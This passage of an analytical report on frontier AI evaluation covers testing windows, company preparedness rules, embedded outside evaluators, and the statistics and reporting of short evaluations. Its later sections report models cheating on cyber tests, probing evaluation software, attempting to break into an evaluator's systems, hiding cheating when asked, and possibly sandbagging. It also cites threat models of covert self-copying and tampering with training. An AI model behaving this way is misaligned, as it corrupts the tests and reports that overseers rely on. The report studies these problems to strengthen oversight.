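Precaution also fails if the safeguards don't exist yet. The same post estimates that recent classifiers that screen for weapons-related requests took teams of engineers months to develop. So OpenAI commits to start work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. But in April 2025 it had not specified safeguards for the "Critical" level. The framework called for a halt to development until those safeguards were specified, and OpenAI expected to update the text before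 any model reached that level. Constantin reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, after Astra had come close to the threshold.

According to the Frontier Model Forum, a developer that has chosen strong safeguards in advance can continue its assessments during a limited release. The developer might restrict the model to trusted partners or cap each customer's use. The Forum considers this low-risk mainly when the concern is misuse by attackers with few resources.

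The developer then has to show that the safeguards hold, since it no longer claims that the model can't help an attacker. If it stops measuring capability because the safeguards are already on, it never finds out whether its quick tests were right.

### Company rules for quick and slow tests

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 separates quick tests from slow ones. Its "scalable evaluations" are automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores set in advance that suggest a model may have reached a dangerous level. Its "deep dives" gather further evidence and may include expert red teaming, laboratory studies or assessments by outside organisations.

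OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that "more frequent deployments require scalable evaluations." OpenAI could now improve models with less training than before, so it released new versions more often. For this reason, the company says it built automated tests that can "keep up with this faster cadence" alongside the deep dives.

Every model the framework covers goes through the scalable evaluations, and staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for a deep dive. If no score reaches its indicative threshold, the group may recommend no further action. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

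Relying on a test score to trigger deep dives is a weak point, because a dangerous model may score below the indicative threshold if the automated test is too hard or the elicitation is poor. The deep dive that would have exposed the error may then never take place. OpenAI describes deep dives as "periodic" in its introduction, but its rules on measurement set no interval for them. A fixed timetable, like the one in METR's post, would catch some of these errors because it doesn't depend on an alarming score.

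The AI Security Institute described a similar series of escalating tiers for its own work and gave the time each takes. The light tier uses automated tests and takes a few days, or one to two weeks including quality checks and reporting. Surprising results lead to a standard tier with manual elicitation and some red teaming, which takes another one to two weeks. The highest tier can include uplift studies and takes several weeks. Running all three in sequence would take well over a month, longer than any window in the published cases.

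As of 1 September 2026, OpenAI still referred readers to the April 2025 framework when it rated Astra, although it had announced the rewrite two weeks earlier. Anyone planning around these rules may want to check for a new version.

Under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic publishes periodic Risk Reports, so some of the analysis follows a regular schedule instead of a model's launch. Outsiders can examine the reports without the pressure of a release date. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions several reviews by METR over the previous year. Anthropic says it brings in outsiders because "we can't publicly share all the information relevant to our safety work". Some of it would help attackers, and some is commercially sensitive.

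However, the review may come late. SecureBio was still reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons in mid-October, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. If Anthropic had released a much stronger model in September, SecureBio's conclusions would have described the situation before that release.

### Asking the staff

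Developers sometimes replace a long measurement with a questionnaire, mostly when they want to know whether a model speeds up AI research. OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability in this area is a model that helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Measuring that directly would mean following researchers through projects with and without the model for weeks or months, while a survey takes an afternoon. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 used a small survey of Anthropic staff as part of the evidence that the model could not replace an entry-level researcher.

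Such a survey is weak evidence, partly because it has few respondents. Suppose none of 15 employees thinks the model could replace a junior colleague. Even if they were a random sample, up to 18% of all staff could disagree with them, at 95% confidence. A larger survey would narrow that range, but it would still measure employees' opinions rather than the model's capabilities.

People can also be wrong about their own speed. In a trial METR published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. Employees judging whether their own company may release a model could instead underestimate how useful the AI is, since many of them benefit from the release.

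Staff see things that a benchmark omits, such as whether a model can work on a project unsupervised for a week. A developer would learn more from them by asking about particular events (which tasks they handed over last week, and how much they had to redo) and checking a sample of the answers against its records. Asking the same questions about each model would at least show a trend.

### Evaluators inside the companies

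In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding independent evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment. An embedded evaluator works inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic expects these evaluators to observe models during training, speak to staff and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. It acknowledges that there are no standards for what they should see or how they should report, and no settled system for paying them.

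By the end of November, both companies had announced their first arrangements.

| Evaluator and company | Staff and duration | Subject | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people; duration not given | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No veto; METR can publicly dispute redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Not given | Chemical and biological chapter of the August Risk Report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
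| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models covertly subvert control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports; OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No results on internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI | Not given | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Not given |
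| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not given | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings public |

The details about Anthropic come from a Reuters report carried by NDTV. Most of the details about OpenAI come from thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a critical commentary that quotes the announcements at length. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the research lab Transluce, gives the length and purpose of the lab's work.

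These periods are longer than a release window. Transluce's six weeks contain 30 weekdays and Apollo's four months contain more than 80, compared with the 20 business days in the EU code. Evaluators who already know the company's systems can also start on a new model without spending the first days on contracts and access.

Evaluators given the same label have very different access. At Anthropic, METR's staff have company hardware and roughly the same access as the internal risk teams, but can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that its evaluators receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". thezvi points out that they can't read the company's internal messages, and that none of the four firms has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows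 its own safety rules. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, and who had been closely involved in METR's work on the Hugging Face incident, regard the terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge.

This criticism fairly describes the first round, although thezvi also calls the choice of evaluators good and the work worthwhile. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI described METR's assignment as narrower than METR had proposed. The publication terms could have been more restrictive. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but if OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

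Another gap is that none of OpenAI's four pilots measures how much a model helps a novice with biology or how well it attacks computer systems. They cover alignment, monitoring and the inner workings of models. At Anthropic, SecureBio is reviewing an existing report on biological risk rather than running a trial. Embedded evaluators may eventually take on such dangerous-capability tests, but so far the work they have moved out of the release window has mainly been on scheming and loss of control.

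### Which risks need testing during training

The case for embedded evaluators depends on when harm can occur. Apollo Research's examples of harm before release include a misaligned model running copies of itself inside the company without permission or tampering with its successor's training. The Hugging Face breach, which happened during a safety evaluation, was a real case of harm before release.

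According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers can test for misuse by people with few resources close to release, because such misuse becomes a serious concern only when many people can use the model. Autonomous and deceptive behaviour can do damage earlier. So can any capability that would be valuable to a sophisticated adversary, such as a foreign intelligence service, which might steal the weights during training. On this view, a novice-uplift study can wait for a nearly finished model, while tests for scheming and autonomous hacking should begin on checkpoints.

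OpenAI moved towards this position after the breach. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence of the kind used in aviation, but OpenAI treats this as an aspiration and is still working on a framework for it.

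Testing a model during training is harder than testing a finished one. The Forum notes that it raises unsolved technical problems, and an unfinished model may fail a task that it would complete a month later. Outsiders also know less than the developer about its training runs. Apollo Research accepts this, but argues that detecting scheming takes expertise that product teams don't need, and that an outside reviewer can inspect secret material and publish only the conclusion. The credibility of that conclusion depends on how much access the reviewer had, so the disputes over redactions and interviews matter.

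### Do these arrangements excuse short windows?

A developer that can point to periodic trials, precautionary safeguards and embedded evaluators has less reason to give other testers more than a few days. This concern is realistic, since some testers told Axios in July 2026 that their time had already shrunk. But a full trial wouldn't fit in any release window anyway. Twenty business days is half the length of the Active Site sessions, not counting recruitment or analysis.

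The reply is correct about trials, but evaluators mostly run short of time for other work. They need several days to a few weeks to elicit the final model's best performance, read its failed runs, repeat tests after a late bug and write a test for an unexpected ability. They can't finish this work on an older model, and six months later is too late to affect the release. Apollo needed this kind of time with Claude Opus 4.6, and running a laboratory trial in a different half-year would not have provided it.

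A short window is therefore easiest to defend when the model closely resembles one already studied at length and the developer can still restrict access after release. For a large jump in capability, or for open weights, slow work done before or after the window is a poor substitute for more days within it. If a developer offers an evaluator three days on the grounds that deeper studies happen at other times, the evaluator can ask when the last such study took place, which models it covered and when the next one will be. If the developer has no answers, the quick tests are the only evidence available.

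## How much a result from a short evaluation can support

A model that completes a task in a dangerous-capability evaluation without cheating can do that task, but a model that fails might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or better tools. Most scores from short evaluations are therefore lower bounds on what a model can do.

UK AISI's April 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, include both kinds of result. One test used a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and UK AISI estimates it would take people 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and that no model had completed it before. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

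UK AISI concludes from these successes that the model can at least attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, once somebody has given it access. The agency doesn't claim more, because the simulated network had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alerts.

The model didn't complete a second network, "Cooling Tower", which tests attacks on operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary IT part, so UK AISI warns that the failure doesn't necessarily show that the model is bad at attacking operational technology.

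### When a failure counts as evidence

A model's failure is evidence of inability once the evaluator has ruled out other likely explanations, such as too small a token budget. Mythos Preview had up to 100 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones and was still improving at that limit, so its average of 22 steps is a lower bound. By contrast, METR saw only modest gains beyond 5 million tokens when it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so that model's failures are stronger evidence of inability.

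UK AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether extra tokens still let a model solve harder tasks. UK AISI explains that an evaluator can use the tokens for one long attempt or several shorter ones. A plateau in performance applies only to the approach tested. A model that gains nothing from a longer attempt may still succeed on a fresh one, so the evaluator has to repeat attempts as well as extend them.

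Evaluators also need to separate refusals and broken runs from real failures. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government institutes, recommends searching transcripts for refusals, formatting errors and misread instructions. Suppose a model makes 40 attempts, of which 8 succeed, 20 fail and 12 end in a refusal or a crash. Its success rate is 20% if all 40 count and 29% if the 12 are excluded. Using the higher figure assumes that the 12 would have succeeded at the same rate as the other 28, which may be wrong if the model refuses the hardest tasks most often. Evaluators can make that assumption visible by reporting both rates.

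NAAIMES also warns that a provider may serve a degraded version of a model, for example because it configured the model incorrectly or compressed it to save computing. Average scores may not reveal this. The paper suggests running a few practice questions and comparing the results with published scores. An unreleased model may have no published scores, so the evaluator would need the developer's internal ones.

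A model might also underperform on purpose. METR looked for signs of this in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's reasoning, using a monitor that had caught 79% of artificial examples in an earlier test. A monitor with that detection rate can't rule out deliberate underperformance, so METR also relied on the model's results matching the trend and other benchmark scores, which makes a large hidden ability less likely.

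Even strong evidence that a model can't do a task applies only to the budgets and scaffolds in use at the time. On MirrorCode, a test from the research organisation Epoch in which models rebuild existing programs, a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not. That is ten times UK AISI's token limit on The Last Ones. As token prices fall, more attackers will be able to afford such budgets.

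### The arithmetic of few attempts

If a model's true success rate on a task is p, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still compatible with n failures, at one-sided 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Attempts, all failed | True success rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
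| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Three failures on a task are weak evidence that a model can't do it, because a model that succeeds more than half the time could still fail three times by chance. The five-day schedule above, with three attempts at each of 40 tasks, can therefore support a claim about the average over all the tasks but hardly any claim about a single one.

An evaluator can afford many more attempts at one critical task. At the earlier example's price of $5 per million tokens and rate limit of 5 million tokens a minute, 59 attempts capped at 100 million tokens each could cost $29,500 and take up the full rate limit for just under 20 hours. Doing the same for all 78 tasks in the example suite could cost $2.3 million, so the evaluator has to decide which failures matter most.

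A few successes also leave the true success rate uncertain. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at The Last Ones, which is compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65% (a two-sided 95% interval). That range is too wide to rank the model precisely, but it excludes a rate near zero. Even at 7%, an attacker who could try ten times would have a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

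A perfect score is also a lower bound. Ten successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate as low as 74%, and they don't show how much harder the tasks could get before the model failed. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, describes this problem in its narrow cyber tasks. Only six of them would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. UK AISI keeps that low limit to compare models over time.

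Evaluators can learn more from each attempt by recording how far the model got. With pass-or-fail scoring, an attempt that stops at step 2 of The Last Ones gets the same score as one that stops at step 31. The average number of steps completed showed a gap between Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 that would have been hidden if all their failed attempts had been scored the same.

All these bounds assume that the attempts are independent and that nothing in the set-up blocks them all. If a necessary tool is missing, 59 failures are no more informative than one. Each bound also applies to only one task. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* warns that common analyses of benchmarks can conflate different notions of performance. Ten attempts on The Last Ones estimate the success rate on that network but sample only one network.

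UK AISI has released a tool, optstop, that continues testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough. This saves compute, but the evaluator should report the stopping rule, because the simple formulas above assume that the number of attempts was fixed in advance.

### How far estimates have moved

Evaluators have tested several models a second time or reanalyzed the original runs. The results can differ because they tested another checkpoint, gave the model more tokens, or changed the test or its scoring.

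| Model and test | What changed | First result | Second result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, The Last Ones | Newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Cooling Tower | Newer checkpoint | Not completed | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, one cyber task of over eight hours | Token limit removed | Below 100% | 100% |
| o1 and o3, VCT | Harder answer format | 59% and 59% | 35% and 44% |
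| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 50% time horizon | Seven faulty tasks dropped | 2 hours 42 minutes | 3 hours 28 minutes |

The Mythos Preview results show how quickly a finding can go out of date. UK AISI received the newer checkpoint after its first report and published the new results the following month. Because the newer checkpoint was a different version of the model, its results don't show that the first tests were too short. Chance may also explain some of the change. If the two checkpoints were equally capable, nine successes in 20 attempts would be split at least as unevenly as 3 and 6 about 37% of the time. The improvement on Cooling Tower makes it less likely that chance explains the whole change.

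The GPT-5.5 result isolates the effect of effort, since the model and the task stayed the same. So do UK AISI's comparisons of token budgets, in which the larger budget increased the best models' time horizon about sevenfold.

The format of the virology test also affected the scores. For its o3 report, OpenAI used an early variant of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in which the model picks a single correct answer, and found no difference between o3 and the older o1. On SecureBio's recommended version, which requires the model to find every correct answer, o3 scored 9 points higher than o1. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, suggest that the easier format may have been saturated. A developer relying on the first comparison could have concluded that o3 was no stronger in virology than o1.

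METR reanalysed its existing results for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Dropping the faulty tasks and counting cheating as success would have raised the model's time horizon to about 5 hours 15 minutes, nearly double the main estimate. METR still considered that far from concerning.

None of these comparisons covers the same finished model on the same tests before release and again months later, with more expert time and better scaffolds. The token comparisons come closest, but they measure the effect of compute, not what another two weeks of skilled elicitation would have found.

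### Results that overstate a model

A score can also be too high, most obviously when an evaluator counts cheating as success. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that every model checked for cheating attempted it in some cyber tests. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems outside the task, or probed the evaluation software for the answer. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

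These are attempts to cheat, and UK AISI knows of none that succeeded undetected in its published results. Its staff read transcripts by hand to check. But if a model tries to cheat in 10% of runs, the chance of at least one attempt in ten runs is 65%. When a result depends on three successes, a single undetected cheat would account for a third of them. An evaluator with little time should therefore start by reading every successful run on the hardest tasks, since there are usually few of these and the conclusion depends mostly on them.

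Asking a model whether it cheated is a poor substitute for reading its transcripts. In UK AISI's experiments, models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. UK AISI warns that pressure on outside evaluators to move quickly may leave too little time to read transcripts. This matters because cheating can greatly change a result. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating.

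Flawed tasks can make a model look less capable than it is, for example when files are missing, or more capable, for example when a solution was left in the environment. A broken task can also lead a model to cheat. UK AISI once misconfigured a cyber task, making it impossible to solve, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. The attempt failed but triggered a security alert.

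A model may get an inflated score without misbehaving during the test, because it saw the questions in training or practised on very similar ones. METR cites the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified in support of its finding on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but expects that the model was trained directly on similar tasks.

Evaluators can inflate a score by tuning prompts on the same questions they use for the final score. NAAIMES calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests tuning on 70% to 80% of the questions and scoring on the rest. On VCT, that would leave 64 to 97 of the 322 questions for scoring, and the standard error of a score near 50% would roughly double, from 2.8 points to between 5 and 6. The guidance adds that the number of tuning questions matters more than the percentage. If 50 are enough for tuning, scoring on the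 other 272 gives a standard error of about 3 points.

### What a report should state

Readers need to know the conditions of a short evaluation to judge it. The table lists eight things a report should state and shows whether METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max states them.

| Item | Why it matters | METR's report |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of access | Shows how much time the evaluators had | Yes, day by day |
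| Checkpoint | Shows whether they tested the released version | Yes, with a warning about a possible bug |
| Safeguards on or off | A refusal can look like inability | Not stated |
| Token budget | A low limit can cause failures | Yes, 32 million per attempt, with results at lower budgets |
| Attempts | Determines how wide the margins are | Partly: 385 runs on the two main suites, but no number per task |
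| Expert hours | Shows how much elicitation and reading was possible | Not stated |
| Tests planned but not run | Reveals gaps that the scores hide | Partly: exclusions and unfinished checks, but no original plan |
| Who reviewed the text | Shows who could have changed or blocked it | Yes, OpenAI's communications and legal staff |

METR's report fully meets four of the eight criteria and partly meets two, which is good by current standards. It omits the safeguard status, which matters most for its cybersecurity tasks because a model might refuse them. It also omits the expert hours, so a reader can't tell whether two people or ten worked on the evaluation during the two weeks. UK AISI's April post on Mythos Preview states the token budgets clearly and gives the number of attempts on The Last Ones, but not on Cooling Tower. It also omits the dates of access, the safeguard status and the expert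 hours.

Published standards cover part of the list. *STREAM (ChemBio)* has 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, including the exact model version, the safeguards active during testing, the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty. Reports should also state what result would disprove their conclusion and how long staff had to interpret the results before release. The summary checklist doesn't include expert hours, tests planned but not run, or the developer's control over the text. These details matter more for outside evaluations done in a short time than for developers' own reports, which STREAM mainly addresses.

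Reed and colleagues compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with STREAM. They found seven criteria that no report met on any test, including giving full details of elicitation and stating the conditions that would disprove a conclusion. The reports came out before STREAM, so these results are a baseline and don't show that the developers broke any commitments. All three authors helped write STREAM, and they invited the companies to dispute their judgements before the comparison was finished.

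Leaving out human scores can change how a reader judges a model's results, as an example from Reed and colleagues shows. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models on six chemical and biological tests, and the new model looked like a modest improvement. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, the model was ahead of the experts on three tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the experts took a harder version of the virology test.

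Standards for other designs are less complete. The NAAIMES guidance recommends that evaluators record the model version, provider, settings and safeguards, and keep full logs, but it covers only automated tests, not agentic suites, expert assessment or uplift studies. It also does not specify which steps evaluators should prioritize when resources are short. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces a US draft from January 2026, also covers only automated benchmarks, though it notes that these may be particularly useful when time or expertise is limited.

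Most of the list takes little effort to fill in because the evaluator already has the information, except the original plan, which nobody can reliably reconstruct afterwards. NAAIMES considers it best practice to write and approve the experiments and a draft of the results report before receiving the model. This uses no time in the release window and lets a reader compare the plan with what the evaluators ran.

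Some details, such as the content of biological questions, could help an attacker. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends giving these details to an independent body and publishing that body's statement in the report. Access dates, token budgets and the number of attempts rarely need such protection.
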